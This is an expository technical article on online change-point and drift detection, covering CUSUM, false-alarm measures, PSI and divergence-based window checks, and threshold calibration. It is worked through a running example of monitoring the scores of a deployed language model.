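# Online change-point and drift detection with bounded false alarms and constant cost per observation

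## Watching a stream of scores for a change

Sequential change-point detection is the branch of statistics for detecting a change in the distribution of observations that arrive one at a time. It began in factories in the 1920s, when Walter Shewhart drew the first control charts to show when a production line had gone out of control. In 1954, E. S. Page published CUSUM, which statisticians still use as a benchmark for new procedures. Engineers have since applied the same mathematics to power grids, seismic sensors and network intrusion, and researchers now apply it to deployed language models.

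In the standard problem, observations X₁, X₂, X₃, … arrive in order. They follow a baseline distribution f₀ before an unknown change-point ν and a different distribution f₁ from ν onward. After each observation, a detection rule either raises an alarm or waits for the next one. The alarm time T must be a stopping time, meaning that whether the alarm comes at observation n can depend only on the first n observations. Wang and Xie (2022), in *Sequential change-point detection*, mostly treat f₀ as known, because operators usually have plenty of data from normal running, and f₁ as unknown, because nobody can say in advance what will break. False alarms are harder to control when the baseline is uncertain.

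Lowering a detector's threshold helps it catch changes sooner but makes false alarms more frequent. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) shows this on a simulated stream of normal observations with standard deviation 1, whose mean moves from 0 to 0.1 at observation 500. The shift is too small to see in a plot of the data. CUSUM with a threshold of 2 raised the alarm 60 observations after the change. Lowering the threshold to 1 led to a false alarm at observation 112.

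### From interactions to scores

Conversations with a chatbot have to be turned into numbers before a detector can monitor them. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, proposes recording each completed interaction as a prompt, a response and any feedback from the user or a tool, then computing one score from that record and, if need be, the earlier history. Monitoring the stream of scores tests whether the system's behaviour has changed, not whether any one answer is good. The change may come from the prompts, the model, the documents it retrieves, its tools, the users' feedback or the policy on refusals, and an alarm on the score alone does not show which.

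Xie's paper is a short discussion piece without experiments. It mainly cautions that the textbook assumption of independent observations fits a deployed model poorly, because users adapt their prompts to earlier answers and the turns of a conversation share a context. A change in such a stream is a change in the distribution of the next score given the past, and a guarantee that assumes independence may not hold.

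Several quite different numbers can serve as the score. A log-probability ratio compares two models on a single token (a word or piece of a word). If the deployed model produced token w with probability p(w), and a reference model would have given it probability q(w) in the same context, the ratio is log p(w)/q(w). Individual values are noisy and can have either sign. Their average over the tokens that the deployed model samples is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

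D(p‖q) = Σ p(w) log [p(w)/q(w)],

which is zero only when the two distributions agree. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat.

A distance between output distributions takes in every token that the models might have produced at that point. The KL divergence can itself play this part, computed over the whole vocabulary, and *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026), a paper on undisclosed steering of deployed models, suggests it alongside the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. KL has an awkward property, however. It becomes infinite as soon as q gives zero probability to a token that p can produce, and that happens easily when sampling settings cut off unlikely tokens. The Jensen–Shannon divergence gets round this by comparing each distribution with their average m = (p + q)/2:

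JS(p, q) = ½ D(p‖m) + ½ D(q‖m).

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is symmetric and always finite, and with logarithms in base 2 it lies between 0 and 1 bit. The Qwen Pilot Team (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, chose it for these reasons when comparing language models token by token before and after reinforcement learning. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026) applies it to coarser data, pooling the token counts of all of a model's responses before comparing them, which gives one number per batch instead of one per interaction.

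A task score records whether the response did its job, such as whether the model refused, whether the code ran, or whether a user corrected the answer. It is usually the score closest to what an operator cares about, but like the other scores, it can miss a great deal. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (Song, 2026) gives the reason in a proposition. For independent observations, if the score has the same distribution before and after the change, no test that uses only the scores can detect the change more often than it raises false alarms. Tracking refusals will therefore not reveal that the model's code has got worse if its refusals stay the same, and measuring distance from a reference will not reveal a move to different behaviour that is just as far away.

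### How often the alarm is false

Suppose that nothing ever changes, and write P∞ and E∞ for probability and expectation in that case. The usual measure of false alarms is the average run length, or ARL: E∞[T], the expected number of observations before the first false alarm. A designer picks a target γ and requires E∞[T] ≥ γ. The probability of false alarm, or PFA, is P∞(T < ∞), the chance that the detector ever raises an alarm, however long it runs. (Bayesian authors use the same initials for the chance that the alarm precedes a change whose time is random, as Polunchenko and Tartakovsky (2011), in *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection*, do.)

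These two requirements differ greatly. Song considers a rule that raises an alarm at each observation with probability 1/γ, independently of the past. Its mean waiting time is γ, so it meets the ARL target exactly, but it is certain to raise a false alarm eventually, so its PFA is 1. A PFA below 1 leaves some chance that a false alarm never comes, which makes the ARL infinite.

An intermediate criterion is the chance of a false alarm within a fixed stretch of monitoring. One version bounds P∞(T ≤ H) for a chosen horizon H. Another bounds the chance of a false alarm in the next m observations, given none so far, wherever that window starts. *Sequential Control of False Positives in Online Change Point Detection* (2026) uses this moving-window version for daily tests, with a 30-day window as its example. People who respond to alarms can plan around such a probability more easily than around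 an ARL. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), a system for monitoring language models that choose between options, sets its alarm levels by simulation so that at most 5% of streams without a shift trigger an alarm. This limit holds for streams that resemble the simulated ones and have the same length.

An ARL on its own says little about when the false alarms fall. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, makes the point with a lottery: toss a fair coin, and raise the alarm at observation 1 on heads and at observation 7 on tails. The ARL is (1 + 7)/2 = 4, but half of all runs end in a false alarm at once. Stretch the lottery to an ARL of 10,000 by moving the late alarm to observation 19,999, and set it beside a rule that raises an alarm with probability 1/10,000 at every observation:

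| False alarm within the first | Constant chance, ARL 10,000 | Coin toss, ARL 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 observation | 0.01% | 50% |
| 1,000 observations | 9.5% | 50% |
| 10,000 observations | 63% | 50% |
| 20,000 observations | 86% | 100% |

Like the coin, a real control chart can have a raised chance of a false alarm at the start. Ramdas takes standard normal observations and a chart that raises an alarm if the first exceeds 1.282 or any later one exceeds 2.362. Its ARL is 100, and its chance of a false alarm on the first observation is 10%, against 1% for a chart with the same ARL and a constant threshold. But if a shift of one standard deviation is present from the start, it detects the shift on the first observation 38.9% of the time, against 9.2% for the constant-threshold chart.

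How much this matters depends on the stream. If the run length is roughly geometric, as under the constant-chance rule, the ARL determines its whole distribution, including the chance of a false alarm in any window. Polunchenko and Tartakovsky report that for independent, identically distributed observations, the run lengths of popular detectors become close to geometric as the ARL grows. They add that this need not hold for other streams, and recommend window-based measures there. Given what Xie says about dependence, language-model scores are often not independent and identically distributed, so it is worth checking the early false-alarm rate when an ARL is quoted for them. Detectors built on e-detectors, a class of running statistics, limit the chance of a false alarm in the first t observations to at most t/γ.

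### Delay, and the evidence in each observation

The detection delay, T − ν, is the number of observations between the change and the alarm. It depends on when the change comes and what the detector has seen by then, and no rule minimises the expected delay for every change-point at once. Theorists therefore use worst-case measures. Gary Lorden's measure, from 1971, takes the worst change-point and the worst history before it. It is the largest value of E[(T − ν)⁺ | X₁, …, Xₙ] with n = ν − 1, where the plus sign counts an alarm before the change as zero delay. Moshe Pollak's measure, from 1985, takes the worst change-point but averages over the histories that had not yet caused an alarm. It is the largest value of E[T − ν | T ≥ ν].

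Lorden's figure is never smaller than Pollak's, and Polunchenko and Tartakovsky find it too pessimistic for practical use. It seems the safer choice, though, where somebody could time the change for when the detector would be slowest to respond. The fast-starting chart does worse than the constant threshold by Lorden's measure, with an expected delay of about 11.5 observations against 10.8, counting an alarm on the first changed observation as a delay of 1.

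How short the delay can be depends on how much each observation tells about the change. The log-likelihood ratio of an observation x is log f₁(x)/f₀(x), the logarithm of how much more probable x is after the change than before. Its expected value is −D(f₀‖f₁) before the change and +D(f₁‖f₀) after it, so a running sum of these ratios tends to fall while all is well and to climb once something has changed. D(f₁‖f₀) is the average evidence that each post-change observation supplies. For a large ARL target γ, the smallest achievable worst-case delay is approximately

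log γ / D(f₁‖f₀),

and CUSUM attains it when f₀ and f₁ are both known. Caution about false alarms is therefore cheap. A tenfold increase in the ARL adds only 2.3/D observations to the delay, while halving the evidence per observation doubles it.

Here f₀ and f₁ are distributions of the score, whatever score is used. The score may be a log-probability ratio between two models, but its value for a token is generally not the log-likelihood ratio that a detector needs. The two are equal only if the observations are the tokens themselves and the two models are the deployed model after the change and the same model before it.

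### What each observation costs

Statisticians usually measure a detector's cost in arithmetic and memory. Constant cost means that the time and memory needed per observation do not grow with the length of the stream, though some algorithms achieve this only on average, with an occasional slow step. A detector that reconsiders every past moment as a possible change-point has to store and search the whole stream, so its work per observation grows in proportion to its running time, which Wang and Xie call impractical. CUSUM keeps a single number and updates it with one addition and one comparison. A sliding window of the last w observations also stops the growth, but searching it for an unknown kind of change can take on the order of w² operations per step, and w must be at least about log γ divided by the smallest KL divergence worth detecting.

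For language models, computing the score often takes more computation than running the detector on it. A forward pass takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so a reference model with eight billion parameters needs about sixteen billion operations per token. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), a method for verifying that a provider runs the model it claims to run, feeds the prompt and the finished response through the reference model together, which often gives three to five times the throughput of generation. Other signals need no extra pass. *SHIFT-JEV* takes the entropy of the model's choice and the margin between its top two options from the pass that made the choice. Only one of its checks needs a further pass, with the options in a different order. This doubles the computation for scoring, and the system uses it only with a model of 0.6 billion parameters.

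Outside auditors have fewer choices because many commercial services, as *The Invisible Editorial Layer* notes, return sampled text without probabilities. They have to estimate a distribution from repeated calls. *One Token Is Enough* (2026), which identifies models by their one-word answers, compares two models on a question only if each has given at least ten valid answers to it.

Labels arrive even later. *DriftGuard* (2026), a monitor for toxicity filters, can use delayed reviews, weak labels or disagreement between models as proxies to estimate how much toxic content the filters miss. A label that arrives a week late adds a week to any detector's delay. Scoring only one interaction in ten cuts the scoring expense by nine tenths but makes the delay ten times as long, measured in interactions.

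### One stream for comparing detectors

Delays are comparable only on the same stream, so this section uses one example. For each interaction, an operator runs a deployed model and a reference model on one shared context and records the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their next-token distributions in bits. Before the change, the scores are independent and roughly normal, with mean 0.30 and standard deviation 0.10. The change raises the mean to 0.35 and affects nothing else. The operator wants an ARL of 10,000, which at 1,000 scored interactions a day means one false alarm every ten days on average.

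These numbers are idealised. A baseline of 0.30 suits a reference that differs from the deployed model, such as an older version. If the reference were an exact copy, only rounding errors would separate the two, and *IMMACULATE* (2026) builds an audit on the stable, predictable distance that such errors produce. Real divergences also may not be normally distributed. The Qwen Pilot Team found values near zero at more than 83% of token positions after one training method and more than 98% after another, and the average divergence was higher near the start of a response. A detector whose guarantee assumes a normal distribution would need recalibrating on scores like those.

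In the idealised case, the KL divergence between two normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ and means δ apart is δ²/(2σ²), which here is 0.05²/(2 × 0.10²) = 0.125 nats. The log-likelihood ratio of a score x is 5(x − 0.325). A score of 0.45 therefore counts 0.625 nats towards a change, and a score of 0.25 counts 0.375 nats against. Since the natural logarithm of 10,000 is 9.21, the formula for the best delay gives 9.21/0.125, or about 74 observations. This figure is approximate, and a good detector can have a somewhat shorter delay at this ARL, because the formula leaves out terms that stay bounded as the ARL grows.

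A rule that uses one score at a time does far worse. For an ARL of 10,000, its alarm threshold must be 0.672, which is 3.72 standard deviations above the baseline mean. After the change, a score exceeds that threshold about once in 1,550 observations. A detector has to combine many scores to do better.

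## Comparing windows of data: PSI and KL divergence checks

Production monitoring systems usually pool scores into histograms. The operator sorts a reference sample and each new batch of scores into the same bins, and raises an alarm if the two histograms differ by more than a threshold. The usual measure of the difference is the population stability index (PSI). It comes from banking, where analysts use it to check whether current loan customers still resemble those on whom the bank built its credit-scoring model. Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues note in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) that PSI has become something of an industry standard in banking. Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, calls it the dominant tool for monitoring deployed AI systems too.

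Suppose there are k bins, and bin j holds a share qⱼ of the reference sample and a share pⱼ of the recent batch. Then

PSI = Σ (pⱼ − qⱼ) log (pⱼ/qⱼ).

The PSI is the sum of the KL divergences in the two directions, D(p‖q) + D(q‖p), where D(p‖q) = Σ pⱼ log (pⱼ/qⱼ) runs over bins instead of tokens. A bin that held 10% of the reference and holds 15% of the batch adds 0.05 × log 1.5, or about 0.02, to the PSI. Both measures compare histograms of any kind of score, so they also apply to the running example, where the scores are themselves divergences.

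These checks need little computation. With ten bins, finding the right bin for a new score takes at most four comparisons, and updating the histogram takes one addition. Computing the divergence takes k logarithms at the end of the batch. A sliding window, which drops the oldest score whenever a new one arrives, must also store the bin of every score it contains. Either way, the time per score and the total memory are constant, even in the worst case.

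The customary PSI thresholds are rules of thumb. A PSI below 0.1 counts as little change, 0.1 to 0.25 as moderate change, and anything higher as significant change that calls for action. Some users set the upper threshold at 0.2, including *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI. Ba objects that these thresholds don't correspond to a fixed false-alarm rate, because that rate depends on the number of bins and the sample sizes.

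### Divergence without drift

An estimated divergence is almost always positive, even when nothing has changed. A finite sample never fills the bins in exactly the right proportions, and the divergence cannot fall below zero, so sampling errors push it up and never cancel out. For small errors and n observations,

2n · D(p‖q) ≈ n Σ (pⱼ − qⱼ)²/qⱼ,

which is Pearson's chi-squared statistic. If the reference distribution is known exactly and nothing has changed, this quantity approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. One degree is lost because the shares must add up to 1. The mean of that distribution is k − 1, so the estimated KL divergence averages about (k − 1)/(2n). Ten bins and 100 observations give 0.045 nats from noise alone. The PSI adds the divergence in both directions and averages twice as much, 0.09.

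Often the reference is itself a sample, of size m, and its errors add to those of the batch. Ba gives the rule for this case, which Yurdakul and Naranjo established in 2021: nm/(n + m) times the PSI is approximately chi-squared with k − 1 degrees of freedom. With ten bins and two samples of 100, the PSI therefore averages 9 × (1/100 + 1/100) = 0.18 when nothing has changed, well above the 0.1 warning line. The same rule gives the chance of crossing each customary line by accident:

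| Size of each sample | Average PSI without drift | Limit for a 5% test | Chance of exceeding 0.1 | Chance of exceeding 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.18 | 0.338 | 83% | 35% |
| 200 | 0.09 | 0.169 | 35% | 1.8% |
| 500 | 0.036 | 0.068 | 0.3% | almost 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.018 | 0.034 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

Ba checked the approximation by simulation with five bins. A test meant to give 5% false alarms gave 5.8% with two samples of 100 and 5.1% with two samples of 500. Treating an estimated reference as exact caused a much larger error, raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 32% with two samples of equal size and five bins. The same calculation gives about 49% for ten bins.

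The approximation needs an expected count of at least about five in every bin. Below that, Ba recommends simulating the threshold. An empty bin can make the PSI infinite, and a category with a 1% share has a 37% chance of being absent from a batch of 100. Ba therefore prefers the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two histograms when some categories are rare. If the reference is known and the divergence is measured in nats, 8n times the divergence follows the same chi-squared distribution.

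With very large batches, a calibrated threshold can flag changes too small to matter. With 100,000 observations, ten bins and a known reference, a 5% test rejects at a PSI of 0.00017, which nobody would act on. For this reason du Pisanie and colleagues are wary of p-values in large samples, although they also find the rules of thumb hard to justify. An operator can require a batch to exceed both the chi-squared threshold, which tests for any change, and the rule-of-thumb threshold, which judges the size of the change, before raising an alarm. Ba similarly advises reporting the estimated divergence alongside the p-value.

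### False alarms from repetition

A 5% test has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time it is run on data without a change. Over 60 independent days without a change, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or 95%. Whether this matters depends on the operator's requirements. The daily 5% test has an average run length of 20 days. The operator in the running example accepts one false alarm every ten days on average and could even use a 10% test, but neither test would suit an operator who wanted a PFA below 1.

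Watching many features multiplies the tests again. With 14 independent features, each tested at 5%, the chance of a false alarm on a single day is 51%. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, so each feature here would be tested at 0.36%. It works even if the features are dependent, because the chance of at least one false alarm is never more than the sum of the individual chances. Ba recommends the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead, which limits the expected proportion of false alarms among the flagged features and detects more real changes. Both corrections cover the tests made on one day but don't account for repeating them every day. Applying Bonferroni across days would require a fixed last day, which a monitor that runs indefinitely doesn't have.

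In the ICLR workshop paper *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) measured false alarms from five common detectors over simulated months. Each month consisted of 30 daily batches drawn at random from the same set of about 30,000 census records with 14 features, so every alarm was false. Singh averaged the results over five random seeds. The detectors were PSI with ten bins and a threshold of 0.2; the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions; maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a kernel distance; least-squares density difference (LSDD), which estimates the squared gap between two densities; and adversarial validation, which trains a classifier to tell new data from old.

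PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days with batches of 50, on 29 with batches of 100, on 12.2 with batches of 150 and on 1.6 with batches of 200. With batches of 300 or more, it raised none. Singh therefore recommends PSI only for batches larger than about 200, a cutoff specific to this dataset and threshold. If all 14 features had well-filled bins and an alarm on any one counted, the chi-squared approximation would predict about seven alarm days at a batch size of 100, far fewer than the 29 observed. Rare categories, which leave bins nearly empty, probably explain some of the gap.

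The KS test averaged at most 0.4 alarm days per month and MMD averaged no more, though a single 5% test would be expected to give 1.5. These tests evidently ran below their nominal level, so the study shows little of the accumulation that its title suggests. The effect of the Bonferroni correction is also unclear. Singh reports that it cut false alarms substantially with some loss of detection, but in the detailed results KS, MMD and LSDD have the same false-alarm counts with and without it at every batch size. The level used was also about 0.7%, twice what dividing 5% by 14 gives.

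Some detectors that raised few false alarms also missed real drift. Singh gradually shifted the age feature over ten days, by between 5 and 20 years, and measured the share of those days with an alarm. For the 20-year shift, with batches of 200, KS raised an alarm on 90% of days, PSI on 84%, LSDD on 74% and adversarial validation on 46%. MMD raised none, which Singh attributes to its default kernel settings. For the 5-year shift, PSI raised an alarm on 40% of days, KS on 30%, LSDD on 8%, and MMD and adversarial validation on none.

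### Setting thresholds for repeated checks

Three proposals from 2026 replace the customary cutoffs with thresholds that have a stated false-alarm rate. The simplest uses simulation to set the threshold for a single check. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) describes RiskGate, a system that blocks an AI agent's actions when its behaviour drifts. RiskGate keeps windows of the agent's last 300 transaction outcomes and last 200 tool calls, and computes the KL divergence of each from its reference. To set a threshold, it draws 5,000 artificial windows from the reference distribution and takes a high quantile of their divergences. With a 1% false-alarm budget split between the two windows by Bonferroni correction, this is the 99.5th percentile. Simulation works even when some categories have few observations, where the chi-squared approximation fails.

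The 1% limit applies to each check separately and assumes that the reference distribution is exact. The system checks again at every action, and successive windows share nearly all their data, so the chance of a false alarm over a session can be much higher than 1%. RiskGate also adjusts its thresholds in response to feedback, and the simulated guarantee no longer holds for the adjusted thresholds. Marín and Chaudhary report no experiments, so the system's false alarm rate in practice is unknown.

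*Sequential Control of False Positives in Online Change Point Detection* instead simulates a whole monitoring period. The paper calls its moving-window probability a sequential family-wise error rate, since the family-wise error rate is the chance of at least one false alarm among a set of tests. The procedure generates many streams without a change, runs the daily test on each, and records the smallest p-value within the window. For a 20% target, the cutoff is the value that 20% of those minima fall below. The cutoff accounts for the dependence between tests because the simulated tests overlap in the same way as the real ones.

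In the paper's experiments, each daily test searched the previous seven days for a change. The results below are for a single normally distributed feature, a 14-day window and a 20% target. The Šidák correction in the last row is slightly less strict than Bonferroni and is exact for independent tests.

| Daily rule | False alarm within 14 days | Shift of one standard deviation found within 14 days |
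|---|---|---|
| Simulated cutoff | 22% | 57% |
| Fixed 5% level | 31% | 64% |
| Bonferroni | 11% | 45% |
| Šidák | 12% | 47% |

Fourteen independent 5% tests would have produced a false alarm 51% of the time; the rate was only 31% because of the overlap. Bonferroni and Šidák ignore this overlap, so they used barely half the permitted error and missed more real shifts. The simulated cutoff is reliable only if the simulated streams resemble the real ones, and the paper warns that gradual movement in the baseline would violate the method's assumptions. On smartphone data, the method found 86 change-points in 34 of 40 people, but there was no independent record of which were real.

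The third proposal needs no simulation of the stream. Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Statistical process control via p-values*, chart the p-value from each check and raise an alarm when it is at or below α. A p-value is valid if, without a change, it falls at or below any level α with probability at most α. The chance of a false alarm in the first t checks is then at most tα, however the checks depend on one another. Summing the chances that no alarm has yet come gives

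ARL ≥ 1/(2α) + 1/2,

measured in checks. If each p-value remains valid given everything that happened before it, the bound improves to 1/α. For a 5% test the two bounds are 10.5 and 20 checks. Applied to RiskGate's 1% level, the first guarantees only 50.5 checks on average before a false alarm, though the true figure may be much higher.

When an operator compares every batch with the same reference sample, the bound of 1/α still holds if the batches are independent. The average then covers all the reference samples the operator might have drawn, so an operator with an unlucky sample could have false alarms much more often than once in 1/α checks. A larger reference sample reduces this risk.

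Nguyen and Wang also combine the newest p-value with those from earlier checks. Twice a weighted average of p-values is a valid p-value under any dependence, though the average itself generally is not. With a weight of 0.2 on the newest p-value and geometrically declining weights on older ones, the chart stores only one number and updates it at each check. It signals at the 5% level when the average falls to 0.025 or below. This rule is demanding because if the newest p-value is 0.5, it alone adds 0.1 to the average and prevents an alarm. The paper also describes other averages that give small p-values more influence.

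### What a window loses

In the running example, the mean score rises from 0.30 to 0.35. With ten bins that each hold a tenth of the baseline, the true PSI between the distributions before and after the change is 0.24. Binning loses little information, since it lowers the KL divergence only from 0.125 to 0.118 nats. The customary threshold of 0.25 delays detection more, because with daily batches of 1,000 scores and a known reference, the PSI would exceed it on only about half the days after the change.

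A calibrated KL check can meet the example's ARL target of 10,000 observations with separate windows of 100 scores, each tested at the 1% level. The alarm threshold is about 0.108 nats, and a window wholly after the change exceeds it about 85% of the time. The average delay is about 140 observations, compared with 74 from the formula for the best possible delay. Meeting the same target without assuming that the checks are independent requires a level of about 0.5% and adds only a dozen observations to the delay.

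Windows of 1,000 scores, tested at the 10% level, have the same ARL. They are slower to detect this change but faster to detect a much smaller one. The delays in the table come from the chi-squared approximation, averaged over the points within a window at which the change might fall:

| Mean after the change | Average delay, windows of 100 | Average delay, windows of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 140 | 660 |
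| 0.325 | 700 | 820 |
| 0.3125 | 3,600 | 1,200 |

Short windows do badly in the last row because each check ignores the data from earlier windows. If the mean rises to 0.3125, a window of 100 has only a 2.8% chance of raising an alarm, and ten such windows have a 25% chance of raising at least one. Pooled into one window of 1,000, the same scores would raise an alarm 86% of the time, with roughly the same chance of a false alarm. Ten results just below the threshold are strong evidence together, but separate checks don't combine them. Sliding windows have the same weakness because they drop older scores.

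The right window length therefore depends on the size of the change, which the operator does not know in advance. Adaptive methods such as ADWIN choose the length from the data. Other methods use no window and carry the evidence forward from one observation to the next.

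## Page's CUSUM

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, keeps the evidence from earlier scores while that evidence, on balance, favours a change, and discards it otherwise. It needs the baseline distribution f₀ and an assumed distribution f₁ after the change. It computes the log-likelihood ratio ℓ(x) for each observation x, which is 5(x − 0.325) in the running example.

### From every possible change-point to one number

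Suppose that n observations have arrived. If the change came at observation k, the evidence for it is the sum ℓ(Xₖ) + … + ℓ(Xₙ). Nobody knows k, so CUSUM takes the largest of these sums:

Sₙ = max over k = 1, …, n + 1 of [ℓ(Xₖ) + … + ℓ(Xₙ)].

The last candidate, k = n + 1, means that no change has come yet. Its sum is empty and counts as zero.

Computed this way, the statistic would need the whole stream. But a new observation adds the same amount, ℓ(Xₙ), to every candidate that was already in the running, so their order never changes and one that has fallen behind can never catch up. Only the leader matters, and its total is now Sₙ₋₁ + ℓ(Xₙ). Its one new rival is "no change yet", at zero. Therefore

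Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + ℓ(Xₙ)), with S₀ = 0,

and the alarm comes when Sₙ reaches a threshold h. The detector stores one number, and in the running example it updates that number with a subtraction, a multiplication, an addition and two comparisons. This cost is constant in the worst case, not only on average.

Here are eight scores from the running example, worked by hand:

| Observation | Score | ℓ | Running sum | CUSUM |
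|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | +0.175 | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| 2 | 0.28 | −0.225 | −0.050 | 0 (reset) |
| 3 | 0.21 | −0.575 | −0.625 | 0 (reset) |
| 4 | 0.45 | +0.625 | 0.000 | 0.625 |
| 5 | 0.37 | +0.225 | 0.225 | 0.850 |
| 6 | 0.30 | −0.125 | 0.100 | 0.725 |
| 7 | 0.41 | +0.425 | 0.525 | 1.150 |
| 8 | 0.39 | +0.325 | 0.850 | 1.475 |

At observation 2 the total would have been 0.175 − 0.225 = −0.05, so CUSUM resets to zero. It rises from observation 4 onward, except for a small drop at observation 6. The final value, 1.475, is the sum of the last five ratios, so observation 4 is the most likely change-point if there has been a change. *Change Detection Algorithms*, a chapter of Basseville and Nikiforov's textbook, locates this point by counting the observations since the last reset. It describes CUSUM as a sliding window whose random length depends on the data. The chapter also derives CUSUM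 as the gap between the running sum and its lowest value so far. At observation 8 that gap is 0.850 − (−0.625), which is again 1.475.

The reset prevents a long normal period from delaying detection. Without it, the running sum would fall by 0.125 nats per observation on average before a change, reaching about −1,250 after 10,000 normal scores. It would then take about 10,000 changed scores to bring the sum back to zero.

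In *Many Steps into One*, Zhou, Rong and colleagues (2026) found this fault in software agents that store answers for reuse. Two systems, ExpeL and ACE, decide whether to keep a stored item by counting votes for and against it, with no limit on the credit it can build up. The researchers applied counters of this kind, and a CUSUM, to 156 stored answers that had become unreliable because the underlying facts had changed. By the end of the stream, the counters had left about half of these answers in service and CUSUM had left 2%. The average delay, capped at 10,000 uses, was about 4,000 uses for the counters and 67 for CUSUM. The CUSUM also weighted failures against successes according to each answer's failure rates before and after the change. But in a separate comparison, a counter with equal weights and a reset needed only about four to six times as many uses as CUSUM, so the missing reset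 probably explains most of the gap.

### Choosing the threshold

If the baseline observations are independent and really follow f₀, CUSUM satisfies

ARL ≥ eʰ.

The proof uses the related Shiryaev–Roberts statistic. The bound holds for any choice of f₁, because a wrong choice affects only the detection delay. For an ARL of 10,000, it gives h = ln 10,000 = 9.21. The PFA is still 1, since a stream that runs forever will eventually produce enough high scores by chance to trigger an alarm.

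The bound guarantees the target ARL but sets the threshold higher than necessary. The stream splits into cycles, each starting with the statistic at zero and ending when it resets or reaches h. The ARL is the average cycle length divided by the chance that a cycle ends in an alarm. The bound follows because that chance is at most e⁻ʰ and a cycle lasts at least one observation. In the running example, a cycle lasts 3.3 observations on average, and only about one in 44,000 reaches the threshold of 9.21, compared with the maximum of one in 10,000 used in the bound. The true ARL is therefore about 143,000, fourteen times the target.

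For normal observations, a closed-form approximation due to David Siegmund comes much closer. *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of the CUSUM chart* (2024) uses it to balance a chart's costs against its performance. Written in nats, for an assumed shift of δ standard deviations, it is

ARL ≈ (eᵘ − u − 1)/D, where u = h + 1.166δ and D = δ²/2.

With δ = 0.5, an ARL of 10,000 needs a threshold of only 6.55.

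In 1972 D. Brook and D. A. Evans published a method that suits other distributions too. It treats the statistic as a Markov chain, a process whose next value depends only on its present one, and solves one equation for each possible value. Take a counter that adds 1 when a task fails and subtracts 1 when it succeeds, never going below zero, with an alarm at 2. If 5% of tasks fail, the expected numbers of tasks before a false alarm, starting from 0 and from 1, satisfy

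L₀ = 1 + 0.95L₀ + 0.05L₁ and L₁ = 1 + 0.95L₀.

The solution is L₁ = 400 and L₀ = 420, so the ARL is exactly 420. For a continuous score, the operator divides the range from 0 to h into perhaps a hundred cells and solves one such equation per cell, all together and only once, before monitoring starts.

Simulation requires even less theory. *Nonparametric monitoring of sunspot number observations* (2021) uses the data to adjust its chart's limit until the ARL is close enough to the target. The standard deviation of the run length is about equal to its mean, so 10,000 simulated runs estimate the ARL to within about 1%. For an ARL of 10,000, that takes 100 million updates, which an ordinary computer can do quickly.

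A less conservative threshold leaves less margin for error in the baseline estimate. If the true baseline mean is 0.31 instead of 0.30, the ARL at a threshold of 6.55 falls from 10,000 to about 1,500. An error of 0.01 is typical when the operator estimates the mean from 100 reference scores. With 10,000 reference scores, the typical error is 0.001, and the ARL stays between about 8,000 and 12,500.

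### The shortest possible delay

Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, proved that if the observations are independent and f₀ and f₁ are known, CUSUM attains the shortest possible worst-case delay, about log γ / D(f₁‖f₀), as the ARL target γ grows. Roughly, a detector that gives a false alarm only once in γ observations has to wait for a likelihood ratio near γ, because normal data produce one that large about that rarely. Each observation after the change adds D nats to the log-likelihood ratio on average, which gives the 74 observations in the running example.

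Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, proved a stronger result under the same assumptions. CUSUM has the smallest possible worst-case delay, by Lorden's measure, at every ARL that one of its thresholds attains exactly, not only in the limit. Xie and colleagues note that the theorem concerns a slightly different recursion, which lets the stored number go below zero and resets it to zero only before the next addition. With a positive threshold, the two versions raise the alarm at the same time.

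The expected delay is longest when the change occurs while the statistic is at zero. Counting changed observations up to and including the alarm, it is then approximately (u − 1 + e⁻ᵘ)/D. This is 70 at the conservative threshold of 9.21 and 49 at a threshold of 6.55, which gives an ARL of 10,000. Lorden's formula gives 74 for that ARL because it omits bounded terms, which amount to about 25 observations whether the ARL is ten thousand or a million. By Moustakides's theorem, 49 is also the shortest worst-case delay that any detector could achieve on this stream with an ARL of 10,000. If the change comes later, the statistic may already be above zero by chance, and the average delay is a few observations shorter.

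These results concern Lorden's measure. Pollak's measure averages over the histories before the change. Finding the detector with the smallest delay by Pollak's measure was still an open problem in 2017, according to the review in Polunchenko and Raghavan's *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure*.

A Shewhart chart, which tests each observation separately, shows what the accumulated evidence is worth. With an alarm threshold of 0.672 it has the same ARL of 10,000. The CUSUM in this comparison assumes a mean of 0.35 throughout:

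| Mean after the change | Delay, single-observation threshold | Delay, CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 1,550 | 49 |
| 0.40 | 305 | 18 |
| 0.50 | 23 | 8 |
| 0.60 | 4 | 5 |
| 0.70 | 1.6 | 4 |

The simpler Shewhart chart detects jumps of three standard deviations or more slightly faster than CUSUM, because a single score can provide enough evidence. This agrees with a theorem, reported by Xie and colleagues, that for a given false-alarm rate, a Shewhart chart based on the likelihood ratio has the highest chance of detecting a change at the observation where it occurs. A monitor for sudden breakage might reasonably use a Shewhart chart, but it would be nearly useless for detecting a slow decline in quality.

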